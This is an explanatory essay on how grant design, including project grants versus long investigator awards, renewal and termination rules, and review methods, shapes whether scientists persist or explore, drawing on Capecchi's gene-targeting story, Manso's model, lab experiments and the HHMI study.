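# How research funding structures encourage persistence or exploration

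## What a funding scheme decides and how exploration is measured

The governments, foundations and companies that fund research decide whom to support, for how long and on what conditions. These decisions affect whether a researcher continues an established line of work or tries a new one. Economists have studied the effect mostly in American biomedicine, where the largest public funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), awards grants on the advice of panels of scientists.

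*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work. The third was gene targeting, a way of altering a chosen gene in a mammalian cell by inserting a modified copy, which the cell's own machinery swaps for the original. The reviewers thought the new DNA was extremely unlikely ever to find its matching sequence. The NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project, but he put almost all his effort into it. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked. The NIH renewed the grant, and the new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared the Nobel prize in medicine with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies.

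Accounts of the first decision differ. In his 1994 prize lecture, *A Personal View of Gene Targeting*, Capecchi calls it a rejection. The University of Utah's profile, *Mario Capecchi, Ph.D*, says in one passage that the NIH paid for all three projects and in another that it refused to fund the work. In an interview for the Nobel Foundation, *Mario R. Capecchi*, he says the grant was refused "with respect to that project". These accounts are consistent if the panel approved the grant but disapproved one part of it. On that reading, NIH money still paid for the risky project because nobody stopped Capecchi from moving it there, and the real constraint was the renewal date. Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong data in time.

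Capecchi also had better grounds for the bet than the word "gamble" suggests. In experiments that began in 1977, he had injected more than 100 copies of a gene into single cells and found them joined head to tail in one chain, a sign that ordinary body cells contain efficient machinery for matching and exchanging DNA. He then designed the 1980 experiments to pick out the few cells in which the exchange had happened, however rare they were. He and the panel estimated the odds of success differently, and his estimate turned out to be better.

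Still, this is a single success story, and we are less likely to hear from scientists who ignored similar advice and lost their laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues themselves warn that the story may be atypical. Finding out whether a rule encourages exploration, or whether the exploration is worth having, requires comparing groups of researchers under different rules and counting their failures as well as their successes.

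### The parts of a funding scheme

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define a grant as money paid in advance for research whose results nobody can fully specify. A prize pays only after success, and a research contract names what the researcher must deliver. They argue that grants work best where the benefits to society exceed what any private investor could capture and where the funder cannot describe the solution beforehand. Both conditions hold for much exploratory research. Grants take many forms. In the most familiar one today, a scientist proposes a project, other scientists review it, and the agency may later renew it. This form took shape around 1946, when officials of the US Public Health Service took over expiring wartime contracts and set up sixteen review panels. These features need not go together, and each can separately affect whether scientists persist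 or explore.

A funder first decides whether to select projects or people. A project grant, such as the NIH's R01, pays for a specified piece of work over a fixed period, which favours continuing with the plan. An investigator award, such as an appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), pays a person, who can drop a failing idea without asking permission but can also persist with a favourite one unchallenged. Freedom to change topic also depends on how tightly the funder controls the work. A project grant whose terms nobody enforces leaves considerable freedom, as Capecchi found. Tight control favours persistence with the agreed work, unless the funder uses it to order a change of direction.

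A funding scheme also sets the size and length of its grants. A large grant can fund a risky line of research alongside a safe one, but it also pays for staff and equipment suited to the present work, which makes that work harder to leave. A long grant gives researchers time to get results from a slow idea, but it also lets them spend longer on one that isn't working. Alan Gregg, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, complained as early as 1937 that short grants made "a mockery of long-term planning". The foundation's typical project grant then ran for three years.

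Review determines which proposals are funded. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) treats this allocation stage as a separate incentive problem. Averaging reviewers' scores could favour conventional proposals, since an original one is more likely to get a low score from at least one reviewer. Letting one reviewer's strong support be enough would fund more unusual proposals.

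Renewal can encourage or discourage exploration. Azoulay and Li point out that paying in stages allows a funder to try more unproven ideas, because it can stop after a small first payment. But the same arrangement gives researchers a reason to be cautious. If renewal depends on the number of publications, a scientist may squeeze a paper out of a weak project instead of accepting the failure and moving on. Termination rules determine how much that failure hurts the researcher. Ending funding suddenly punishes researchers for bold choices that went wrong, but a funder that never ends a grant has no money left for new projects.

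The last part lies outside any single scheme. When there are many funders with different tastes, a researcher refused by one can go to another and continue the same line of work. When one funder dominates, as in AI safety, its judgment of a research agenda (a programme of work based on one approach to a problem) affects the whole field. Even so, a sole funder that values variety could support more exploration than a dozen that copy one another.

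### When exploration and persistence pay

Exploration means trying a line of research whose chance of success is poorly known, partly to learn whether it works. Persistence means continuing a line already under way, whether or not the evidence still favours it. The economic literature usually contrasts exploration with "exploitation", the use of approaches already known to work. Exploitation is narrower than persistence, because a scientist can persist with something that has never worked. One scientist's persistence can also be exploration for the field as a whole, as it was in mammalian genetics when Capecchi persisted with one idea between 1977 and 1984.

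A small invented example shows why neither is good in itself. Suppose an established line yields one useful result a year. An untried line yields nothing while the researcher tests it; after the test it turns out, with a probability of 10 percent, to yield five results a year, and otherwise nothing. Taken alone the untried line looks bad, with an average of half a result a year. But a researcher who can go back to the old line after a failed test expects 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 results in each year after it. With a test of T years and a horizon of N years, exploring pays when

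1.4 × (N − T) > N, that is, when N > 3.5 × T.

A one-year test is worthwhile if the researcher has four years to work with. A four-year test, roughly the time gene targeting took from application to proof, is worthwhile only if the researcher has more than fourteen. If a researcher who fails loses the laboratory and can't return to the old line of work, the expected yield after the test falls to 0.5, and exploring is never worthwhile, however much time is available. The scientific odds are the same in every case in this example, and only the time allowed and the consequences of failure change whether exploring is worthwhile.

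Funders also bear risk differently from the people they fund. Azoulay and Li imagine a project that costs $1 million and will almost certainly fail to cure cancer. No sensible scientist or firm would stake everything on it. Yet 200,000 such projects, costing $200 billion in total, would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success. This figure holds if each project has one chance in 100,000. The chapter gives the odds as 0.00001 percent, which is a hundred times smaller and would reduce the chance of at least one success to about 2 percent. The calculation also assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is not true of projects that all rest on one hypothesis.

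Azoulay and Li give Alzheimer's research as their example of a field with too little variety. For many years the NIH's Alzheimer's funding went mainly to the hypothesis that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid forms clumps that kill neurons, at the expense of work on inflammation, oxidative stress and another protein, tau. By the time they wrote, drug candidates based on amyloid had failed repeatedly. Those failures make the hypothesis less likely but don't refute it, so the stronger criticism of the funding is that so few of the alternatives were seriously tested. Testing alternatives also takes patience from the funder. The NIH's persistence made exploration possible in genetics, where a panel it set up in 1958 ran symposia and wrote research standards for the young field, and applications grew tenfold in about twenty years.

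### How studies measure exploration

Studies cannot measure exploration directly, because it depends on how likely a researcher thought success was before starting. They instead measure the effects exploration should have, and each of these measures can mislead.

New keywords are one such trace. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with terms from a fixed list, which held 24,767 terms in 2008. Azoulay and colleagues date each keyword from the first year it tags any paper in PubMed, then average the ages of the keywords in a scientist's papers for each year. Young keywords suggest work near the frontier, but they also suggest work on fashionable topics, where the risk may be small because hundreds of laboratories already study them. An experiment that is unlikely to succeed but uses familiar material carries old keywords, so it looks unexploratory by this measure.

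Exploration can also be measured by how far scientists have moved from their own earlier work. The same study calculates what share of the distinct keywords in a scientist's work after a given date also appeared before it; a low share indicates a change of direction. The average share was only about a tenth among its comparison group of 393 winners of early-career prizes. Scientists with ordinary successful careers therefore replace most of their keywords, and any effect of a funding rule has to be judged against that turnover. The measure also does not account for risk. A scientist who leaves a difficult problem for an easy one in another field counts as an explorer, while one who spends seven years on gene targeting may show almost no change.

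Citations provide another way to measure exploration. If researchers take more risks, more of their papers should fall at the top of the citation distribution and more at the bottom. Older papers have had more time to be cited, so each paper has to be compared with others from the same year. As of early 2008, a life-science paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5 percent, while one from 2000 needed 57. Both ends of the distribution matter because better scientists or more money could also produce more highly cited papers. Those explanations don't as easily account for more papers at both the top and the bottom, which Azoulay and colleagues report for HHMI investigators.

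The data are also worst for the least-cited papers. Many failed projects never become papers, and accomplished scientists rarely publish anything that falls in the lowest quarter, which in most years means three citations or fewer. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also count papers that do better than a scientist's best earlier paper or worse than the worst. That helps, but it still misses unpublished work. They also acknowledge that the theory they test predicts that certain incentives produce more exploration, but doesn't predict that the exploration will produce better papers.

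Finally, one can survey researchers about what they intend to do, or read their proposals. Stated intentions can reveal projects that never lead to a publication, and they can separate willingness to take risks from luck in the result. But applicants can claim to be bold without taking any risk, and they have good reason to sound daring to one funder and dependable to another. Capecchi's proposal illustrates the difficulty of relying on stated intentions. It listed three projects, and a reader could not have known from it that one would take up nearly all the work.

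Researchers will aim at any of these measures that a funder starts to reward. Azoulay and Li warn that tracked outcomes become incentives, and they doubt that most measures now in use meet basic requirements, such as being hard to inflate and meaning the same thing in different fields. They recommend collecting several at once. For exploration, a change of topic together with a wider spread of results is more convincing evidence than either alone.

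### Treatment and selection

Suppose that the researchers under some scheme do explore more than others. The scheme may have changed what they do, which economists call a treatment effect. Or it may have attracted and picked people who would have explored anyway, which is selection. Write Y₁ for the amount of exploration a scientist does with the award and Y₀ for the amount the same scientist would do without it. The average gap between funded and unfunded scientists is then

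E[Y₁ − Y₀ | funded] + (E[Y₀ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded]).

The first term is the treatment effect on those who got the money, and the second is selection. A raw comparison gives only their sum. For example, HHMI (2007) announced Capecchi's Nobel prize as that of an HHMI investigator. He was one by then, so a tally of prizes by employer would credit HHMI with his, although an NIH project grant funded the decisive, risky work.

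Selection can still be useful to a funder, because giving bold people more money may increase exploration even if no one behaves differently. But whether to expand a scheme depends on whether it changes behaviour or mainly selects explorers. Extending rules that change behaviour to more researchers should produce more exploration. A scheme that mainly finds explorers soon brings in people who are not explorers as it expands, and it takes explorers away from other funders.

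The cleanest way to isolate the treatment effect is to award the money by lottery, so that the second term is zero on average. Funders dislike giving money to weak applicants, so Azoulay and Li suggest screening out proposals below an acceptable standard and holding a lottery among the rest. Where a funder supports everyone above a cut-off score, researchers can compare applicants just above and just below it, but the result holds only for borderline cases. If neither method is possible, they can match funded scientists with unfunded ones who have similar records. Matching accounts only for recorded traits, which seldom include a taste for risk.

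All of these methods start from a pool of candidates, so they miss the scheme's effect on who enters the pool. For example, a lottery among applicants to a ten-year award cannot show whether the award's length changed who applied. Comparisons between individuals can also overstate the gain to a field. If two laboratories have the same idea and only one gets the grant, the winner's record improves a great deal, but science may gain only a somewhat earlier publication. Azoulay and Li therefore recommend comparing whole fields when the question is about a field.

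Funders have run few such experiments, and many don't track what happened to the applicants they rejected. Azoulay and Li attribute this partly to the conservatism of people who benefit from the present system, and partly to fear that mixed results would give politicians an excuse to cut budgets. A trial would also have to be large and last for years to separate a funding rule's effect from luck, because the most important results of exploratory research are rare and arrive late.

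## Why renewal rules change which project a researcher picks

Capecchi knew that his funding would end if his risky project had no results by the renewal date. Most researchers in that position would choose a safer project, and economists have a model of why. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) presents the model mainly for companies and their managers, but also applies it to tenure in research departments. The model combines two standard problems: how long to try an untested option when a familiar one is available, and how to pay someone whose work you cannot watch.

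### A known method and a new one

In the model a researcher works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The known method succeeds with probability p. Nobody knows how good the new method is. People at first expect it to succeed with probability m, which is lower than p. If it works once, they raise their estimate to s, which is higher than p, and if it fails they lower it. A researcher who explores tries the new method in the first period, keeps it after a success and goes back to the known method after a failure. Counting only successes, this is better than using the known method twice when

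m + m × s + (1 − m) × p > 2p, that is, when m > p / (1 + s − p).

Because s is larger than p, the right-hand side is smaller than p, so the new method can be worth trying even when it looks less promising at first. Manso points out that what a researcher learns is worth more when a whole team can copy it. Other laboratories can likewise use what one laboratory finds, so a science funder may want more exploration than a researcher would choose alone.

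The funder can see whether the researcher succeeds or fails, but not which method the researcher used or whether the researcher did any work at all. Manso looks for the cheapest set of payments that would make the researcher choose to explore. Paying for a success in the first period doesn't help, because the known method is more likely to produce one. The funder should pay instead for two successes in a row, and for a success that follows a failure, so that a researcher who has failed keeps working. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

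The funder should sometimes pay for early failure. Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is at least as strong evidence that the researcher tried the new method as two successes would be. This holds when (1 − m) / (1 − p) is at least m × s / p², where m is the new method's chance of succeeding at first, s is its chance of succeeding again after a success, and p is the familiar method's chance of success. Paying for failure also attracts people who would rather do nothing, so the funder has to combine it with a large reward for later success.

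The funder also has to share the result of the first period if it learns it before the researcher does, because otherwise the researcher can't drop a method that failed. For routine work, Manso concludes instead that the funder does better to withhold the result, because the researcher will do the same thing next period whatever happened.

Manso's model is about wages, but a science funder mostly controls renewals, so the model applies to grants partly by analogy. A renewal that depends on early results works like a reward for early success. Reviewers can also learn something about what the researcher tried from a progress report. Manso notes that an employer with even rough information about what a worker tried should use it alongside the results. A funder that can tell an honest failed experiment from idleness therefore has less need to forgive every failure.

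### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. The known method succeeds half the time. The new method is either good, in which case it succeeds 90 percent of the time, or bad, in which case it succeeds 10 percent of the time. The probability that it is good is 0.3. Its first trial therefore succeeds with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The researcher tries the new method once and keeps it only if it works. The probability that it works in the first period and again in any particular later period is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. After a first success, it therefore succeeds 0.25 / 0.34, or about 74 percent, of the time. The first trial fails with probability 0.66, and the researcher then returns to the known method, which contributes an expected 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33 successes in each later period. Exploring thus yields 0.34 expected successes in the first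 period and 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58 in each later period, compared with 0.50 in every period from the known method.

| Funding rule | New method tried first | Known method throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 0.34 + 0.58 = 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Three periods | 0.34 + 2 × 0.58 = 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Four periods | 0.34 + 3 × 0.58 = 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Four periods, but funding stops after a first-period failure | 0.34 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.09 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.25 |

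Exploring produces on average 0.16 fewer successes than the known method in the first period and 0.08 more in each later period, so it takes two later periods to break even. In the last row, only the renewal rule changes. The new method fails its first trial 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the known method, so the cut-off hurts the explorer more and the known method becomes the better choice.

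The same figures show why feedback is necessary. A researcher who never learned the result of the first trial would have to use one method throughout, and four periods of the new method would yield only 4 × 0.34 = 1.36 successes. The figures also meet Manso's definition of radical exploration. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.25 under either method, so paying for them would not encourage the researcher to choose the new one.

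An early cut-off can also delay exploration without preventing it. If the illustration runs for five periods and funding still stops after a first-period failure, the researcher's best plan is to play safe until the first renewal and then try the new method. That plan yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.08 = 1.54 successes on average, against 1.50 for playing safe throughout and 1.34 for exploring at once. By this reasoning, some of the exploration researchers do after tenure is work they had put off.

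### Why the funder has to promise in advance

After a failed first trial, the funder has a new reason to stop funding the researcher. Suppose in the four-period illustration another applicant would produce 0.52 successes a period, while the researcher, now back on the known method, will produce 0.50. Replacing the researcher for the last three periods gains 0.06 successes in total. The exploration has already happened, so stopping seems to have no downside.

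But a researcher who expects this will choose the known method at the start. The funder then gets 1.25 successes from the researcher and, after a first-period failure, 0.5 × 3 × 0.52 = 0.78 from the replacement, or 2.03 in all. If the researcher believes the funder's promise to continue, the funder gets 2.08. The funder has to make that promise before the researcher chooses a method, and keep it even when breaking it looks sensible, since those are the cases the researcher worries about.

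The size of the gain depends on how productive a replacement researcher would be. If a replacement would produce more than about 0.55 successes a period, the funder in this illustration does better by keeping the option to stop funding, even though the researcher then chooses the safer project.

Manso's general result also depends on what researchers are tempted to do. The threat of termination discourages idleness, but it also makes the safe method more attractive. The funder should therefore terminate more often than would be efficient once the first result is known if researchers are mainly tempted to do nothing, and less often if they are mainly tempted to do safe work. Academic researchers seem more likely to be tempted by safe work, because they usually want to do research and are free to choose something safe, but this is a judgment about scientists and doesn't follow from the model.

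Manso shows that a series of short contracts makes exploration either impossible to bring about or more expensive than under one long contract. When each contract covers one period, the funder can reward only that period's result. Paying for success leads the researcher to use the known method, and paying for failure leads the researcher to do nothing. For routine work, short contracts do just as well as long ones.

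Tenure is the obvious way for a university to commit itself to tolerating failure. A grant agency can announce a policy instead. The Austrian Science Fund, for example, tells applicants to its 1000 Ideas programme for high-risk research beforehand that it accepts failure, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*. But people may not believe such an announcement. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches with a target failure rate of 30 percent, yet only 10 percent of its experiments failed in the first year. "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted," its leader explained. Scientists have another reason for doubt, because one funder cannot promise how the next will judge a thin publication record.

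### A laboratory test

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions by having people run a computerized lemonade stand. In each of 20 periods, participants chose a location, a price, a colour and a recipe, then saw their profit and one customer reaction. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that had worked well in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The school was the best location, but it needed a very different product. People who moved there usually earned less until they worked out what to sell.

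The experimenters randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. The five main groups held 293 of the 379 people who took part.

| Pay scheme | People | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | just over 80% |
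| The same, but dismissal after period 10 if profits were too low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment on dismissal | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People whose pay depended only on profits made after the first ten periods explored most and also made the highest average profit, 111 francs a period in the experiment's currency. Those paid a share of all profits made 96. People on a fixed wage also lost no pay if they failed early, yet they made only 102. They spent less time on each decision than the first group, and 55 percent of them kept careful records, compared with 82 percent of the first group. Tolerating early failure seems to work better when later success is rewarded.

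The threat of dismissal removed the whole gain in exploration. When participants had to earn 800 francs in the first ten periods to stay, exploration fell from 82 percent of choices to 47 percent. Promising 250 francs, or $2.50, to anyone dismissed raised it to 59 percent. The figures for ending at the school exclude dismissed participants, so the choices in the first ten periods are the fairer comparison. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after period 10, the dismissal payment's effect on finding the school was too small to distinguish from chance.

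People paid only for later profits may guess from this unusual scheme that the experimenter wants them to explore. To remove this hint, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people two pay schemes and had them roll a die to determine which one they got. Of those paid for later profits, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those paid for all profits.

In a smaller experiment, closer to the illustration above, 30 people could look for gold on a mountain that yielded it half the time or on one that would yield it always or never. When the uncertain mountain had a 35 percent chance of being rich, 9 people tried it first if they earned a share of both periods' gold, and 24 did if they earned a share of only the second period's. Ederer and Manso calculated that an employer would then have earned slightly more by paying only for the second period (91.23 against 87.23). When the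 chance was 5 percent, there was little worth exploring, and tolerating early failure in this way would have earned the employer much less (59.47 against 75.53), as more than half the participants stayed at home in the first period.

Random assignment rules out selection as the explanation. But the stakes were an hour's work and about $24, whereas a scientist who loses a grant may lose a career. HHMI's investigator awards offer a field test with realistic stakes but without random assignment. Researchers who did not devise the theory also need to repeat the laboratory result. Huang (2025) and two colleagues registered such a repeat, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, planning for at least 379 participants in China and 144 in the United States. Only the Chinese part includes the threat of dismissal. In March 2026 the registry still listed the trial as under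 way.

### The case for being free to stop

The argument so far assumes that the funder will pay for the new method. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) drop that assumption in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*. They model investors who pay for a first stage and use what they learn to decide whether to pay for a second. An investor with a reputation for standing by its projects would damage that reputation by stopping, so it pays for the second stage even after a bad result. Entrepreneurs will give up a larger share of the company to get such an investor. The investor needs that larger share to cover the cost of continuing with failures, and some projects will never earn enough to cover it.

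Suppose a trial costs $1 million and finishing the project costs another $10 million. One trial in five succeeds. The finished project is worth $40 million on average if the trial succeeded and nothing if it failed. An investor who can stop after a failed trial pays the $10 million only after a success, and expects to gain 0.2 × (40 − 10) − 1 = $5 million. An investor who must finish the project either way expects 0.2 × 40 − 11, a loss of $3 million, and will decline.

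Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call a project more experimental when the investor learns more from its first stage about what the project is worth. Among projects with the same average value, the more experimental ones are more likely to be funded only by investors who are free to stop. If all investors compete for entrepreneurs by promising to be patient, the most experimental projects may get no funding. Frequent stopping may even make failure less frightening, because the closure of one project among many is weak evidence against the person who ran it.

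This fits with evidence that patience helps the projects that do get funded. For example, Tian and Wang (2014) found in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* that companies with more failure-tolerant venture investors were more innovative. Their sample did not include the projects those investors turned away, so their study could not show whether tolerance also affects which projects get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention two early studies, by Ewens and Fons-Rosen and by Cerqueiro and colleagues, that looked at both effects and gave their idea initial support.

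Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of investors may apply only partly to science. They say that governments and universities can fund radical work patiently because they don't need a profit from it, though public agencies also have limited budgets. The model also assumes that an investor has one policy for everything it funds, which fits an agency with published rules better than a foundation that decides case by case.

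After a failure, the researcher in Manso's model drops the new method but keeps the job, whereas the investor in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model keeps funding the same failing project. A funder could protect researchers by ending a line of work quickly while continuing to support the person who tried it. This would cost less than promising to finish every project, although the funder would still have to pay for whatever the researcher did next.

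Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), in *Fostering breakthrough technologies*, ask how a funder should use interim reviews when it wants rare, exceptionally valuable results. In their model, the funder does better to start many projects and abandon those that show little promise early on. With the figures from the earlier illustration, a funder that can pay for 202 project-periods can start 100 new methods, stop the 66 that fail in the first period and fund the other 34 for all four. On average, 27 of those 34 are good, and only 3 of the projects it stopped were good. If it funded every project for all four periods, it could start about 50, of which 15 would be good.

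The advantage of stopping after an early failure depends on how well the first result separates good methods from bad ones. If good methods are slow and succeed only 10 percent of the time in the first period, the same rate as bad ones, the funder can't use that result to tell them apart. A funder that stops after failure could then start about 155 projects but would carry only about 5 good ones to the end, a third as many as if it had waited.

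### Whether researchers would still propose slow projects

The science-policy blog Nintil objects that Vilkkumaa and colleagues treat the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers consider what a funder will pay for when they decide what to propose. If they expect the funder to cut projects early, those with promising but slow ideas may not propose them, leaving the funder with worse projects to choose from.

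Ederer and Manso's dismissal scheme is the closest test of this objection, and it supports the first step. Participants who could be dismissed early turned to safe work even though the rewards for later success were the same. But the experimenters set the threshold low enough to reach without exploring. Playing safe offers less protection when a funder's threshold is so high that ordinary work also misses it. The participants also had only one employer and one task, whereas a scientist can take a slow idea to another funder, and a funder that starts many projects may give another chance to someone it has dropped.

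For the objection to hold, the loss must also outweigh the gain from trying more projects. In the illustration where early results are informative, 30 percent of proposed methods are good. If bad proposals replaced the good ones that researchers withheld, that share would have to fall below about 14 percent, a loss of more than half the good proposals, before stopping early did worse than finishing every project. In the laboratory, the threat of dismissal cut exploration by about 43 percent, which is a large drop but slightly too small to meet that threshold. The comparison is loose because the laboratory figure measures how people ran a lemonade stand, not what researchers would propose.

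The objection is strongest for slow projects. Their early results are the least reliable guide to how they will turn out, so early cuts end many good ones, and the researchers who plan them have the most reason not to apply. A funder could test this by shortening the time to first review in some randomly chosen programmes and comparing the proposals they receive with those sent to its other programmes.

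## Long investigator awards compared with NIH project grants

People in the lemonade-stand experiment risked an hour's pay. To find out whether funding rules have a similar effect on whole careers, Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with similar biomedical scientists who depended on NIH grants. Supporters of funding "people, not projects" often cite their paper, the final version of which appeared in 2011. More than 400 works had cited it when Nintil examined it, and Nintil found none that challenged its results.

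### The two sets of rules

In the early 1990s universities each nominated a few candidates to HHMI, and a jury of senior scientists chose among them. The new investigators stayed at their universities and could change topic without asking permission. Most received a first term of five years, which HHMI has since lengthened to seven. At the end of the term an investigator submitted five papers and a short proposal, then defended them in person before a panel of outside scientists. Investigators published 29 papers on average in their first five years but submitted only five, so a long list of minor papers did not help them. If HHMI refused renewal, it phased out its support over two years, which gave the investigator time to find other money without closing the laboratory.

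An R01 applicant had to plan experiments years ahead and could change course only a little between renewals. Panels often wanted preliminary results, so many applicants proposed work that was already well developed. Review took at least three months, compared with six weeks at HHMI. Grantees whose R01s were not renewed got no further money.

HHMI investigators believed their first review was lenient, and Azoulay and colleagues checked this against the records. HHMI ended about 15 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. An investigator's number of papers made no measurable difference to renewal at the first review. At the second, each extra paper from the preceding term raised the chance of renewal by about 2 percentage points, and each extra paper in the top 1 percent by citations raised it by about 5. An investigator could therefore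 spend the first term on something that failed and still expect to keep the post, but needed results in the second. This is close to the scheme that best encourages exploration under Manso's theory.

Azoulay and colleagues also extend Manso's model to the freedom to change topic. In the previous section's four-period illustration, trying the new method was worthwhile only because the researcher could return to the known one if the first trial failed. A researcher who had to use one method throughout would do better to propose the known one. A project grant can therefore discourage exploration even when the funder never threatens to end it early.

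### Finding comparable scientists

HHMI chose its investigators for their promise, so a plain comparison with other scientists would mostly show that HHMI chose well. Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of runners-up, so they compared the investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes from five American charities. These prizes were one-time grants worth about a third of a typical R01, and the winners still had to raise NIH money.

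Before their appointment, the investigators had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners, and had raised about $1.5 million from the NIH, compared with $1.1 million.

To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues used propensity-score weighting. They estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, degree, career stage and type of laboratory. Four investigators had records that no prize winner matched, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. Leaving them out reduced the groups to 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The analysis then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. In one version, a prize winner with probability p of appointment gets the weight p / (1 − p), so someone with an even chance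 counts as one scientist and someone with a 10 percent chance counts as a ninth of one.

Azoulay and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the appointment date. If investigators went from two top papers a year to five while prize winners went from one to two, the estimated effect would be two papers a year. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lasting taste for risk. But it assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the investigators' output was unusually high in the years just before HHMI appointed them. They therefore preferred to combine the two methods, weighting the prize winners and then comparing changes over time.

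| Extra papers by HHMI investigators | Simple comparison | Weighted comparison | Difference-in-differences | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 5 percent by citations | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1 percent by citations | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |

The last figure is the paper's best-known result, given as 96 percent in its introduction. It is also very uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 23 percent to 215 percent. Still, all four methods find some effect, and the effect is always largest for the most-cited papers.

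The two groups' output was similar for three years after appointment, then the investigators pulled ahead in the fourth or fifth year. New lines of research would produce this delay, but so would using extra money to hire people, whose first papers would take time.

### More hits and more flops

Risk-taking would explain a rise in both very successful and very unsuccessful papers, which talent alone would not easily explain. Azoulay and colleagues counted how often each scientist later beat their own most-cited earlier paper (a hit) or fell below their least-cited one (a flop), adjusting for the papers' ages. They report that investigators had 35 percent more flops than prize winners. The estimates in their table range from 31 to 41 percent for flops and from 35 to 49 percent for hits. The raw averages for flops are almost the same, 3.48 and 3.45 per scientist, so the gap in flops appears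 only after adjusting for differences such as career stage and the rank of the worst earlier paper.

A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the investigators published more papers of every kind, which tends to produce both more hits and more flops. Compared with prize winners weighted to resemble them, the investigators had 25 percent more papers and 37 percent more flops, or about 9 percent more flops per paper. In the simple comparison, they had fewer flops per paper than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues also counted papers in the bottom quarter of all citations, but the increase in those was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The share of papers at the very top clearly rose, but the evidence that the share of failures also rose is weak.

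The changes in topic are more direct evidence of exploration. Among investigators, 8.5 percent of the keywords in later papers had appeared in their papers before appointment, compared with 10.4 percent among prize winners. A wider range of journals cited the investigators' later work. Their keywords were about 2.7 percent younger, or roughly seven months on an average age of 23 years. The estimate is a proportion, though Nintil reads it as 0.027 years, or about ten days, and calls it negligible. Seven months is still a small difference, and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the unweighted difference-in-differences estimate.

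Azoulay and colleagues also asked eight current and former investigators how they had used their freedom. Some were eager to start new projects, such as work on a different disease or organism. Others waited until their first renewal before branching out. The model in the previous section predicts this delay for researchers who expect a strict first review, although HHMI's first review was lenient.

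Between 2003 and 2008, HHMI investigators submitted an average of 3.2 R01 applications each to the NIH, compared with 5.1 for prize winners, and NIH panels gave the investigators' applications worse scores on average. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH panels discourage exploration, though they add that investigators may have put less effort into applications they didn't need. They don't explain why the adjusted estimates in their table have the opposite sign from the raw averages, so this evidence is hard to use.

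### Whether the rules caused the difference

Nintil's main objection is that the weighting uses only information recorded in a database. HHMI's jury also studied each finalist's plans and credentials in depth, and a scientist's papers and grants may not show what convinced the jury. Nintil compares the problem to choosing among fund managers who have had excellent results over the past five years, some through skill and some through luck. If somebody who can tell them apart picks the skilled ones, the rest will look just as good on paper, but their later results will fall back towards the average. The jury's selection could likewise widen the gap between investigators and weighted prize winners, even if HHMI's rules had no effect. The weighted prize winners' output of highly cited papers does decline after the appointment date, and Azoulay and colleagues don't explain why.

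"Incentives and Creativity" acknowledges that HHMI's jury might recognize scientists inclined to explore before their publications show it. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this. Similar panels of senior scientists chose the prize winners in the comparison group, and before the HHMI investigators were appointed, both groups' papers had keywords of about the same age and were cited in equally varied journals. The paper also notes that scientists could not apply on their own, because universities made the nominations. Nintil replies that a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate that kind of scientist.

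Nintil also points out that the investigators were mostly ahead before they were appointed. They had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prize winners before appointment, and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. Subtracting the earlier papers from the career totals gives a ratio of about 3.0 after appointment, roughly 30 percent higher than before. That increase is much less than 97 percent and fairly close to the 44 percent from difference-in-differences alone.

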